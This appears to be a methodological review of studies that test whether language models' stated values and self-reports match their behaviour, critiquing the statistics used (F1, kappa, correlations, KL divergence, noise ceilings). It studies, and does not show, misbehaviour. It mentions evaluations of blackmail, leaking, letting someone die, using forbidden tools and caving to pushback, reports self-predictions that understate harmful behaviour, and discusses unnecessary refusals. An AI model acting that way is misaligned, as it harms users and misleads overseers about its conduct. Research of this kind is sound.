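| Abstract questions / dilemmas | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Forced / forced | −0.20 (p = 0.47) | −0.23 (p = 0.38) |
| Expanded / forced | 0.58 (p = 0.02) | 0.42 (p = 0.11) |
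| Expanded / expanded | −0.04 (p = 0.88) | 0.10 (p = 0.70) |

They report a positive association in the second format. It is statistically significant by Spearman's correlation but not by Pearson's, which uses the actual scores instead of ranks. The two results don't really conflict, because with 16 models the 95 percent intervals largely overlap, running from roughly 0.1 to 0.8 for Spearman and from −0.1 to 0.8 for Pearson. But the evidence is weak, since a simple correction for testing three formats raises the Spearman p-value from 0.02 to 0.06.

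Wang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in an experiment where models chose between a short and a long version of a task. More capable models tended more strongly to choose the short version when the task was tedious. Without Google's Gemini models, the Pearson correlation between this tendency and capability was 0.49 (p = 0.05) and the Spearman correlation was 0.40 (p = 0.11). Wang and colleagues consider Pearson more informative here because it accounts for the size of the differences. That reason is sensible, but either coefficient can have the lower p-value in samples this small, so researchers should choose one before seeing the results.

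Even if the link with capability is real, it might not mean that more capable models are more likely to do what they say. Wang and colleagues also found that preferences become stronger and less contradictory as capability increases, and that alone would raise the correlation.

### Whose lives GPT-4o values more

A neutral option made an even larger difference to a well-known finding about national bias. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. They asked the model to choose between saving people from different countries, with no option to answer that the lives were equal.

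In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o about every pair of 11 countries from that study, in both directions and three times each. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint every time, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. A rank correlation between those scores and any other list would be undefined.

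Khan and colleagues argue that the ranking comes largely from the forced format, not a deep bias. Their experiment shows that GPT-4o treats the lives as equal when the format allows it, but not that the forced ranking is meaningless. They averaged over both orders of the countries, so a tendency to favor whichever came first would have canceled out, and something else must have produced the differences. The model may have a slight leaning that it acts on only when it has to choose. That leaning would still matter in a system that ranks patients or aid requests and can't return a tie. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues estimated how many lives in one country the model would trade for a life in another, so the experiment doesn't test the size of those trade-offs.

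The number of points on a scale doesn't always matter this much. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues had models compare job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values, using scales with four, five or six points. Changing the scale had a statistically significant effect for five of the six cultural dimensions, but the effects were small, between 0.03 and 0.09. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before rating the letters had effects of up to 0.77. The two effect sizes are calculated with slightly different formulas, but this doesn't explain such a large gap.

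### Middle options that models always or never choose

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) tested whether models behave altruistically. In a pilot study, models could favor themselves, favor others or choose a balanced option, and every model chose the balanced option every time. The final test removed that option and used 17 forced choices, such as keeping $100 or donating all of it.

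Forced choice revealed differences between models that didn't appear in the pilot. But in a question about sharing money, a balanced option such as donating $50 is a definite choice, not a tie or an abstention, and a format that allows only $0 or $100 can't record it. The final scores show which extreme a model prefers, even though every model in the pilot had avoided both.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models and people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, with the option to flip a coin instead. People chose the coin flip fairly often, but models hardly ever did. The paper describes this as a bias toward definite answers, even when the task allows indecision.

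This result is hard to reconcile with neutrality rates of 48 to 100 percent unless the form of the neutral option matters. A model might be willing to postpone a decision by answering "it depends" but not to let a coin flip decide which patient gets the kidney. The studies also used different models and topics, so testing this explanation would require an experiment that offered both options for the same cases. Until then, a neutrality rate from one format is weak evidence of how the same model would respond in another.

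Extra options can also change which values a model appears to favor. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) expanded dilemmas from two actions to four and sorted the chosen actions into values adapted from LitmusValues. When the AI system in the story had to act, both people and models moved away from protection, truthfulness, care and justice, and toward wisdom, cooperation and adaptability. When it only gave advice, models chose freedom much less often than they had with two actions. With two actions, a model may have to choose between truthfulness and care, but a third action might preserve some of both. Some of the "it depends" answers in other studies may come from models that would have chosen a different action if it had been offered.

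### Free answers and forced answers about tasks

Robert Gambee's *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?* compared forced and free-form answers from GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models chose between pairs drawn from 12 options, which included harmless creative tasks, dangerous requests such as designing a deadly virus, and doing nothing. The forced format required them to return one of the two options as structured data, while the free-form format allowed any response, including a refusal to choose.

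Gambee fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each set of answers and set the rating for doing nothing to zero. Every task's rating had the same sign in both formats, so a task that ranked above doing nothing in one also did in the other. But the ratings often differed in size, and for some tasks the confidence intervals didn't overlap.

Refusals explain part of the difference. In free-form answers, both models often declined to choose between two harmful tasks, and Haiku wrote in one reply, "I don't have hidden preferences between bad options." The free format therefore provided little data about how the worst tasks rank, and their confidence intervals were wide. The forced format ranked them, but using choices the models would often have refused to make. Both formats give the same answer about which tasks a model wants to avoid, and the refusals are useful evidence of this. The forced ranking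 might matter for a system that has no way to refuse.

### Testing neutral answers against a known solution

Nobody knows whether privacy and care are equally important, so researchers can't tell whether the neutral option made a model's answers more accurate. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* avoids this problem by asking four models about invented preferences that do have correct answers. For example, if someone prefers A to B and B to C, then they prefer A to C. If no preferences connect A and D, the correct answer is that there isn't enough information.

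In some of the tests, models could answer freely and had to point out unprompted that a question had no answer. They did far worse on these questions than on ones with a definite answer, and often made an assumption of their own so that they could answer. When neither of two bundles of items was clearly better, all four models almost always favored the bundle with the best single item, even if that bundle contained nothing else and the other contained 20 items.

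A multiple-choice version with the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped in some tasks. In questions about incomplete rankings, it made Gemini 2.5 Pro better at recognizing when there was no answer, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet also began to choose the option when the answer followed from the information. Harder problems included matching two groups of people so that no two would rather be with each other than with their partners. When the prompt for these problems allowed models to report that no solution existed, they recognized more of the impossible problems but also rejected some that had solutions.

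These tasks test reasoning about other people's preferences, and a model might treat questions about its own values differently. Still, the results suggest that a high neutrality rate can partly reflect how readily a model accepts a neutral option. Evaluators could check this by adding questions with clear right answers. A conflict between a minor privacy concern and a person's life should get a decisive answer, and a choice between two descriptions of the same action should get "equal". If a model answers "it depends" to both, its neutral answers to the other questions are poor evidence about its values.

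## Studies that compare models' statements with their actions

Most published comparisons of models' statements and actions force the model to choose, so neutral answers affect few of their results. Other decisions matter more, such as which answer counts as positive, how many values a correlation covers, and whose ratings define the behavior.

### ValueActionLens: F1 scores from 0.18 to 0.56

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested seven models with ValueActionLens, an evaluation whose 7,392 items cover every combination of 56 values, 12 countries and 11 topics. For each item, the model answers as if it came from a country such as Nigeria and rates how far it agrees with a value in a context such as health, using a four-point scale with no midpoint. It then chooses between two actions written in the first person, one that expresses the value and one that rejects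 it. Shen and colleagues asked each question in eight wordings, averaged the responses, and reduced each average to "agree" or "disagree".

One study used F1 to score how well models' actions matched their statements. Average scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, and the study called the gaps "alarming". But it also counted mismatches, which made up only 14 to 19 percent of items, so each model's actions matched its statements on 81 to 86 percent of items.

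The two results are compatible because "disagree" is the positive class in these F1 scores. The models usually agreed with the values and chose the actions that expressed them, and F1 does not count those matches.

The mismatch counts and F1 scores together are enough to estimate the missing cells of each model's two-by-two table. Rearranging the F1 formula gives

shared "disagree" answers = F1 × mismatches / [2(1 − F1)]

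For GPT-3.5-turbo, that is 0.179 × 1,421 / 1.642, or about 155. Subtracting these and the mismatches from 7,392 leaves 5,816 shared "agree" answers.

| Statement, then action | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the value, acts on it | 5,816 (estimate) | 5,508 (estimate) |
| Agrees with the value, acts against it | 36 | 415 |
| Disagrees with the value, acts on it | 1,385 | 729 |
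| Disagrees with the value, acts against it | 155 (estimate) | 740 (estimate) |

The κ, AC1 and second F1 columns below are estimates for all seven models, calculated with the same method, and are not published results. They are approximate because Shen and colleagues averaged F1 over countries or topics, and that average can differ from the F1 of the pooled answers. If the pooled F1 for GPT-3.5-turbo were 0.15 or 0.21 instead of 0.18, its κ would be 0.12 or 0.17, respectively.

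| Model | Agreement | F1, "disagree" positive | F1, "agree" positive | κ | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84% | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 84% | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
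| GPT-3.5-turbo | 81% | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.76 |

Counting "agree" as the positive answer would have raised every F1 score to about 0.9 and made the models almost indistinguishable. The models' ranking also depends on the statistic. GPT-4o-mini is first on F1 and κ but fourth on raw agreement and fifth on AC1. GPT-3.5-turbo is last on all four.

### The reply on class imbalance

Shen and colleagues address this problem. They say that their coding follows earlier studies, that 70 to 80 percent of responses were "agree", and that F1 tends to fall below 0.5 when the positive answer is so rare. They calculate that random answers would score about 0.3, so most of the observed scores are better than chance.

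The reply is right that a low F1 is normal for a rare answer, but this weakens the case for calling the gaps alarming. The benchmark of 0.3 is also too high for these models. If the models' actions had been unrelated to their statements, their answer rates would have produced an F1 of about 0.05 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.17 for GPT-4o-mini. Both models scored well above those figures.

An appendix to the same paper uses the opposite coding, with "agree" coded as true. GPT-4o-mini had to guess another model's stated value from the action that model chose. Its F1 scores were between 0.78 and 0.83, far higher than in the main results. However, always guessing "agree" would have scored about 0.88 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.95 for Llama if "agree" was the positive answer and the sample had the usual mix of answers.

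F1 can also differ between countries when models are equally consistent in all of them. Llama scored 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda, and Shen and colleagues note lower alignment in Africa and Asia for several models. Each country has 616 items, and Llama averaged about 90 mismatches per country. If both countries had exactly 90 mismatches, these scores would imply 47 shared "disagree" answers for the United States and 19 for Uganda, but agreement would be 85 percent in both. The published mismatch counts are totals over all countries, so they don't show how much of the difference arose this way.

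### Which way the mismatches run

In 1,385 (97 percent) of GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,421 mismatches, the model rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. By the estimates above, it acted on 99 percent of the values it endorsed but acted against only 10 percent of the values it had rejected. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the opposite. In 903 of its 1,106 mismatches, it endorsed a value and then acted against it, which is about 13 percent of its endorsements.

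F1 weights these two kinds of mismatch equally. A developer who worries that a model will endorse honesty and then lie should care mainly about how often models act against what they endorsed, and GPT-3.5-turbo did this least often of the seven. This doesn't mean that its statements guide its actions, because it chose the supporting action about 97 percent of the time whatever it had said.

GPT-3.5-turbo's pattern may come partly from the wording of the actions. In one published example, a model playing a worker in India rejected "social power", which the evaluation defines as control over others and dominance. But it chose an action in which a manager makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. Many people who dislike dominance would choose the same action because it describes competent management. Annotators judged that 88 percent of a sample of 90 actions reflected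 the intended value. The remaining 12 percent is almost as large as the mismatch rate, so some mismatches may be errors in the test.

High agreement isn't strong evidence of consistency either. For GPT-4o-mini, always predicting the supporting action, whatever the model stated, would have been right about 84 percent of the time, while the model's statements matched its actions on 85 percent of items. The corresponding figures are 83 and 85 percent for Claude and 86 and 84 percent for Gemma. The κ of 0.34 to 0.47 for the six newer models suggests a moderate relationship between statements and actions, which neither "alarming" nor an AC1 of 0.8 conveys.

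Other results from the same study also suggest a milder reading. Shen and colleagues calculated the absolute distance between each stated and revealed score before reducing the scores to two categories. For GPT-4o-mini, most of these distances were small, but a few values, such as "independent" and "choosing own goals", had larger ones. One researcher examined 7,106 mismatches for possible harm, and the resulting table listed 480 cases, of which 334 concerned discrimination.

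### VALACT-15K: a correlation over ten values

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 47 people. The participants first completed a standard 40-item questionnaire about ten broad values, such as security, power and benevolence. They then gave advice on real problems from Reddit. In one, a separated father wants to introduce his three-year-old son to his new partner without consulting the mother. Each question offered four actions, each expressing a different value. The full dataset, VALACT-15K, has 3,000 problems with five questions each.

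For each model or person, Huang and colleagues calculated ten questionnaire scores and the share of choices that went to each value. The Pearson correlation between the scores and the shares was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. The researchers describe both correlations as weak and conclude that models and people both have a gap between knowing and acting.

The correlations cover only ten values, so they are very imprecise as evidence about values in general. By Fisher's method, the 95 percent interval is roughly −0.39 to 0.79 for the models and −0.30 to 0.83 for the people. The data therefore can't show whether people are more consistent than models, or whether either correlation differs from zero. Testing more models doesn't help much, because every pair of models made nearly identical choices (correlations of 0.99 or more).

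One value can change such a correlation a great deal. If two lists rank ten values in the same order, except that the first value in one list comes last in the other, Spearman's ρ is 0.45 instead of 1. Pearson's correlation can be even more sensitive to one value with an extreme score. A correlation of 0.32 could reflect one large discrepancy or many small ones, and a table of the ten values would show which.

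The comparison with people depends on how the mean correlation for each group was calculated. It could come from correlating each person's two profiles and averaging the results, or from averaging the profiles first and correlating the averages. The description in *Knowing But Not Doing* fits either method. The choice hardly matters for the models because they are so alike, but correlations between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. If Ann's choices followed Ben's stated values and Ben's followed Ann's, their average profiles would match perfectly even though neither acted on their own values.

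Noise also matters if the 0.41 is an average over individuals, because correcting for it would raise the human figure more than the models' figure. Each person answered about 107 scenarios, and each value was an option in about 43 of them. If someone chose a value a quarter of the time it was available, the standard error of that rate would be about 7 percentage points. People also gave the same answer to repeated questions only 69 percent of the time. The models' profiles contain much less noise because the models answered all 15,000 questions in five wordings, except Grok-4, which answered a tenth of them.

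Agreement coefficients don't suit this design, since no questionnaire item has a matching scenario. Researchers could instead measure how often a model or person chose the option whose value had the highest questionnaire score of the four. Choosing at random would score 25 percent, and the measure would use thousands of choices rather than ten averages.

### KL divergence when a model never gives an answer

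Gu and colleagues compared models' stated rates, each based on ten paraphrases, with their rates in concrete scenarios for 23 questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had similar mean absolute gaps, at 0.371 and 0.355, but their mean Kullback–Leibler divergences differed more, at 0.697 and 0.424. Gu and colleagues concluded that context changes GPT-4.1's internal principles more deeply than Gemini's, while the absolute gap captures surface shifts.

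Both statistics, however, use the frequencies of the same written answers, so neither measures the model's internal reasoning. They differ because the divergence gives extra weight to answers that the model rarely gave when asked in the abstract. The published values are too small for natural logarithms but fit base-10 logarithms, so the examples below use base 10.

| Stated rate | Revealed rate | Absolute gap | KL divergence |
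|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 21% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.50 | Infinite |

The first two rows have the same gap, but the divergence is almost six times as large in the second. The divergence also depends on the direction of the change, as the last two rows show. It is finite when a model's answers are divided in the abstract and it then always makes the same choice, but infinite when its answers are unanimous in the abstract and its choices are then divided.

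Ten paraphrases are too few to measure rates near zero. A model that chooses an option 2 percent of the time has about an 82 percent chance of never choosing it in ten paraphrases. The observed rate would then be zero, and the divergence would be infinite if the model ever chose that option in a scenario.

The published results show signs of this problem. For one question about risk, GPT-4.1's absolute gap is 1.000, so the model always chose one side in the abstract and always the other in the scenarios. The true divergence is infinite, but the reported value is 2.514, so some adjustment must have replaced the zero. On another question about risk, Gemini has a gap of 0.312 and a divergence of 0.000, but two rates that far apart must have a base-10 divergence of at least 0.08. Skipping an infinite term in the sum could cause this error, because the remaining term would be negative and the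 software might round it up to zero.

How zeros are handled can strongly affect an average over 23 questions. GPT-4.1's two largest values, 3.000 and 2.514, contribute a third of its total. Its median is also higher than Gemini's (0.42 against 0.18), so those two values don't explain the whole difference. But GPT-4.1 had the higher divergence on only 14 of the 23 questions, and the mean difference of 0.27 has a standard error of about 0.22. The data don't clearly show that either model is more sensitive to context.

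The absolute gap is safer for small samples because it cannot exceed 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of rates with the average of the two, also stays finite when a rate is zero. Neither measure makes the rates themselves more precise.

Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison. The general questions asked for one of two answers, but Claude gave neutral responses to 84 percent of them on average. That leaves fewer than two decisive answers for every ten paraphrases, too few to estimate a stated rate. Excluding Claude was sensible, but it limits the final comparison to models that stated a principle and omits one that rarely did so but still chose in the concrete scenarios.

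### Constant predictions and noise ceilings

*Strangers to Themselves* correlates models' predictions of their own behavior with the rates measured in nine evaluations. One evaluation measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, with a separate rate for each academic subject. The study had 12 entries, including three models tested both with and without a reasoning mode.

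Many models predicted the same rate for every scenario. On a test of whether they would use forbidden tools under pressure, every model answered that it never would in any scenario. A correlation is undefined when the predictions are constant, and the researchers scored these cases as zero. This is reasonable for their question because they wanted to know whether the predictions show where a behavior is more common, and constant predictions don't show that.

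Scoring constant sets of predictions as zero lowers the average correlation for the methods that produce them most often. In a follow-up experiment, 29 percent of the sets were constant when the models answered about themselves, and 12 percent were constant when they answered about "capable AI agents" in general. The mean correlations were 0.11 and 0.19, respectively. Dropping the constant sets would raise them to about 0.15 and 0.22, so questions about AI agents in general would still produce slightly better predictions.

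Absolute error gives a different result from correlation. In the main experiment, models that saw only a description of the situation predicted their own behavior with a mean correlation of 0.04, compared with 0.16 when the question was about AI agents in general. But the mean absolute error was slightly smaller for predictions about themselves, at 0.25 compared with 0.27. If a model rarely misbehaves, predicting zero is close to the truth in most conditions, even though it doesn't identify the exceptions. The models' predictions about themselves were also too low by 19 percentage points on average, an error that correlation doesn't measure.

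A model's actions can be constant as well. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never chose the harmful action in an evaluation of blackmail, leaking and deliberately letting someone die, so there were no differences to predict. The researchers excluded nine such cases. Counting them as failures of self-knowledge would have penalized models for consistently behaving well.

They estimated a noise ceiling for each remaining case:

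1. Take the measured rate in each condition and the number of trials behind it.
2. Simulate the experiment twice by drawing random outcomes at those rates.
3. Correlate the two simulated sets of rates, and average this correlation over 300 repetitions to estimate the reliability of the measurements.
4. Take the square root of the reliability to get the ceiling.

They excluded six more cases whose reliability was below 0.50, equivalent to a ceiling of about 0.71, which left 93 of the original 108. The filter uses only measured behavior, so it can't favor one prediction method over another.

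When models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had a mean correlation of 0.24 with their own behavior. The median was 27 percent of the ceiling, so noisy measurements don't explain the poor performance. The ceilings may be too high, because the simulation starts from measured rates, whose spread already includes noise. If real differences and noise contributed equally to that spread, the true reliability would be 0.50, but two simulated sets of the original size would correlate at about 0.67.

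### Other models as a baseline

Even a strong correlation between a model's predictions and its behavior wouldn't prove that the model has self-knowledge. All assistants might be more likely to give in to pushback on law than on arithmetic, and a model could base its predictions on that general pattern. *Strangers to Themselves* tests this possibility with several baselines. In all but the last row below, the models saw the exact test questions.

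| Prediction of a model's behavior | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Its own answers about itself | 0.24 |
| Its answers about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

Models' statements about themselves predicted their behavior less well than the average of other models' statements about themselves. On the eight evaluations used for the planned tests, the difference was 0.11 (95 percent interval 0.02 to 0.19).

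Part of this advantage probably comes from averaging, which cancels some of the individual models' errors. The average could therefore beat a model's own answers even if each model predicted its own behavior slightly better than any other single model did. A fairer test compares single sets of answers, which correlated at 0.27 with the behavior of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behavior of other models. This difference of 0.02 is very weak evidence of self-knowledge.

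The baseline also shows how much there was to know. If r is the correlation between a model's behavior and the average behavior of the others, and c is the noise ceiling, then

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

With an r of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.80, for example, 44 percent of the reliable variation is specific to the model. This share was about 4 percent for knowledge of academic subjects, where models do poorly on the same subjects, so poor self-prediction there is little evidence of poor self-knowledge. It was about 97 percent in a test of whether an airline's customer service agent breaks company policy, where accurate self-prediction could have done much better than the baseline. In that test, models' predictions of their own behavior from the opening messages correlated with their actual behavior at only 0.11.

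Self-predictions added a little information beyond other models' behavior. After the researchers controlled for the cross-model average, the models' own predictions still had a correlation of 0.12 with their behavior (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.20). This could reflect self-knowledge or a better reading of the questions.

The same baseline can be applied to VALACT-15K, where a model's questionnaire answers correlated at only 0.32 with its own choices. Another model's choices correlated with those choices at 0.99 or more, and the average choices of the 47 people did so at 0.99. The ten values may therefore be a poor test of self-knowledge, because the models hardly differ in how often they choose each one. The similarity may reflect shared priorities, or the AI system that wrote the options may have written better advice for some values than for others.

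For ValueActionLens, researchers could check whether GPT-4o's statements predict Claude's actions as well as Claude's own statements do. If so, the match between Claude's statements and actions would show only that the two models share views about values.

### When Pearson and Spearman agree

The main results of *Strangers to Themselves* don't depend on using Pearson's correlation. Switching to Spearman's ρ changed no method's average by more than 0.05. The correlation for models' informed predictions about themselves fell from 0.24 to 0.23, and the correlation for other models' answers stayed at 0.35.

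The choice between Pearson's and Spearman's correlation mattered more in a secondary analysis, which compared a model's answers about itself with its answers about AI agents in general. Over the conditions, Pearson's was 0.43 and Spearman's was 0.35. For individual questions, the researchers found that shared answers of exactly zero partly explained the higher Pearson values. When both sets of answers contain a cluster of zeros and some much larger numbers, the gap between the two groups can produce a high Pearson correlation even if the larger numbers are in a different order in each set.

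When Wang and colleagues removed each model family in turn, the link between capability and a preference for shorter tedious tasks was weakest without the Gemini models, where it was borderline by Pearson correlation and weaker by Spearman. This result shows how much the trend depends on one family, not how strong it is across all 20 models. They also compared preferences calculated from each model's own labels for the questions with preferences calculated from the models' consensus labels. The Pearson correlation was 0.64 and the Spearman correlation was 0.62, both with p below 0.01.

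### Self-report, AI judges and human raters

Several studies from 2026 test whether questionnaires predict how models behave. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about behaviors that vary between chatbots, such as unnecessary refusals and unrequested disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times. The direct rating items formed five traits, and Contreras compared the models' scores on these traits with ratings of their replies to 20 ordinary requests. 151 people rated 300 replies, and three AI judges rated all 2,500.

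| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness: adapts and engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference: stays in scope, withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness: refuses and acts cautiously | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness: original and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity: adds disclaimers and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
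| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

On responsiveness, models' self-reports matched AI judges' ratings fairly well (0.53) but had little relationship to human ratings (0.18), so a researcher's conclusion about self-report would depend on which raters they used. Contreras tested the difference and obtained a p-value of 0.042. Length, formatting and enthusiasm didn't explain the link between self-reports and the judges' ratings, so models and judges may share some idea of a good assistant that people don't perceive in the same way.

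The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Of the five traits, responsiveness had the largest correlation with the judges' ratings, and correcting for five tests would raise its p-value to about 0.21. The human ratings were also noisier, with an estimated reliability of 0.47. If self-report matched people's impressions as well as it matched the judges', that noise alone would lower the correlation from 0.53 to about 0.36. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.18, with a 95 percent interval from −0.21 to 0.46, which includes 0.36.

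The overall result is firmer, since the mean correlation with human ratings was 0.09 and the upper end of its interval was only 0.18. Guardedness is the most informative trait because people and judges agreed on it best and its human ratings were the most reliable, at 0.62. The correlation on that trait was −0.14, which noise in the ratings can't easily explain. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

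Replacing ratings with an objective measure can change the result. Verbosity had the highest correlation with human ratings, but self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words in the replies. The judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, and people's ratings at 0.44. People may react more to unnecessary disclaimers and offers than to length.

### Questionnaires about a specific behavior

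In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) got better results by asking models about the specific behavior to be tested. Broad personality questions, such as whether one is a cautious person, predict specific actions poorly even in people. The researchers therefore asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes toward a particular task, such as turning over cards carefully in a gambling game. Each model then did the task in the same conversation.

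Across three tasks, the mean correlation between the models' answers and their behavior was 0.40, within the range found in similar studies of people. The correlation was 0.67 for honesty about confidence, 0.47 for giving in to social pressure and 0.22 for the card game. Under the same conditions, correlations for standard personality traits were near zero, and only 3 of 88 were statistically significant, fewer than expected by chance.

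The figure of 0.40 leaves out a fourth task, a test of implicit bias, where the correlation was −0.59. Models that said they intended to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues treated this task separately because people's conscious intentions often don't control their automatic associations. Including the task lowers the mean to 0.25. The lower figure is the better guide to whether stated intentions predict behavior, since a model that does the opposite of what it says would be a serious problem.

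The mean also hides large differences between models. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an average correlation of 0.75 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.53.

These correlations measure whether each model's answers and behavior changed together when Kocielnik and colleagues varied the temperature, the system prompt and other settings. Contreras instead measured whether models that report more of a trait than other models also show more of it. Suppose every model takes fewer risks whenever it expresses more caution, but the model that claims to be the most cautious takes the most risks on average. Kocielnik and colleagues' method could then give a correlation near 1, and Contreras's a negative one.

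In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see their earlier answers, the link between self-report and behavior largely held for implicit bias and honesty but collapsed for giving in to social pressure. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the behavior itself was almost perfectly stable across conversations for implicit bias, partly stable for honesty and not stable at all for social pressure. A questionnaire can't predict a behavior that doesn't repeat, so the collapse for social pressure may reflect a very low noise ceiling as well as poor self-report.

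### Comparing two scales by their midpoints

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues at Google Research turned statements from psychological questionnaires into requests for advice. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings. Twenty-five models rated how much they agreed with the statements, then gave advice in their own words. To compare the ratings with the advice, the researchers used only scenarios on which fewer than 70 percent of people agreed, so that an obvious right answer wouldn't determine the advice.

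All the models rated themselves below 4 on a seven-point scale of impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the scenarios. Taubenfeld and colleagues see this as a stark inconsistency, but the midpoint of a rating scale isn't equivalent to an even split of choices. The share of impulsive recommendations depends on how attractive the impulsive option is in each scenario, and a cautious person might choose it half the time when the options are closely balanced. The researchers excluded cases with a clear majority, so an even split would be unremarkable for people too.

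Their other comparison avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the models. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait than others did often didn't show more of it in their advice. That is a poor result for self-report, although the order is also hard to predict when models give similar ratings.

The models were instructed to recommend one action without hedging, so the results describe their advice when they have to choose. These forced choices don't look random. Each model gave 20 responses to every scenario, and even where people were evenly divided, an average of more than 91 percent of a model's responses favored the same action. A model can therefore have a stable preference in cases where it would normally hedge, and a questionnaire may still fail to reveal it.

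## Which statistic supports which claim

A researcher who calls a model "consistent" could mean at least seven things. The claim could be that the model's actions match its stated choices on each item, or only that it hesitates over the same conflicts in both formats. The table lists the statistic each claim needs and a plausible but misleading alternative.

| Claim | Data | Statistic | Abstentions | What would mislead |
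|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts as it says, item by item | Matched questions and dilemmas | Raw agreement, with κ beside it | Delete, and report coverage and bounds | Spearman's ρ, which can be 1 when every verdict differs |
| It ranks values in the same order in words and deeds | Many decisive answers per value in each format | τ-b or ρ, with a noise ceiling | Half a win for "equal"; otherwise delete, and report the decisive answers per value | Raw agreement, which can be high when the order is reversed |
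| Its statements predict its actions | Matched items on which the statements vary | How often it acts on a value after endorsing it, rejecting it or abstaining | Keep as a kind of statement and as an outcome | F1, which stays the same when the two lists swap places |
| It is undecided in the same places | The same neutral options in both formats | κ for whether it abstains | Keep, with a category for each kind | Equal neutrality rates, which could come from different items |
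| Its errors run in one direction | Matched items, or two rates on one scale | Counts of each kind of mismatch, or the mean signed difference | Delete, but compare abstention rates too | The mean absolute gap, which drops the sign |
| Its statements are about itself and not AI models in general | Statements and actions from several models | The fit of its own statements minus the fit of other models' statements | Use only items that every model answered | A high correlation between its own statements and actions |
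| It is more consistent than another model | Both models on the same items | The paired difference, with an interval | Score the shared items, and report each model's coverage | Two scores that each follow deletion |

### Why the claims need different statistics

A model's answers can match closely without showing how it ranks its values. Health researchers have separate words for the two properties. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* uses "agreement" for identical scores and "reliability" for the ability to tell people or objects apart.

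Studies that report only a rank correlation have the reverse problem. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier evaluation, STONIC, which compared models' answers to a values questionnaire with how they completed situations in free text. The median rank correlation within a model was 0.04. This is evidence that the two rankings were unrelated, but not that the models often contradicted themselves.

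If the claim is that statements predict actions, the direction in which the statistic is calculated matters. In a case study of toxic comments, Guerdan and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler divergence to pick the best of five AI judges. In one direction, the best judge was Claude Sonnet 3.5, which agreed with people 61 percent of the time on whether to remove a comment. In the other direction it was Mistral Small, which agreed only 6 percent of the time. (Both figures are based on the assumption that people who didn't call a comment toxic would never have accepted that label.) The statements also have to vary, because identical statements can't be used to predict differences in actions.

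Direction also matters for errors. *Strangers to Themselves* included six evaluations in which a high rate means harmful behavior. On these, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general (95 percent interval 11 to 19). On a test of academic knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. The errors therefore tended to flatter the model, which an absolute error would not have shown. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs confirmation.

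The same study includes a control for claims about self-knowledge. It gave each model a record of its own past behavior and asked it to predict the rest, then gave the same record to Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions had a mean correlation of 0.28 with the behavior, compared with 0.19 for the models' predictions about themselves. This suggests that the models relied on the record, and used it less well than Claude Sonnet 4 did. Without the comparison, a researcher might have taken the 0.19 as evidence of some self-knowledge.

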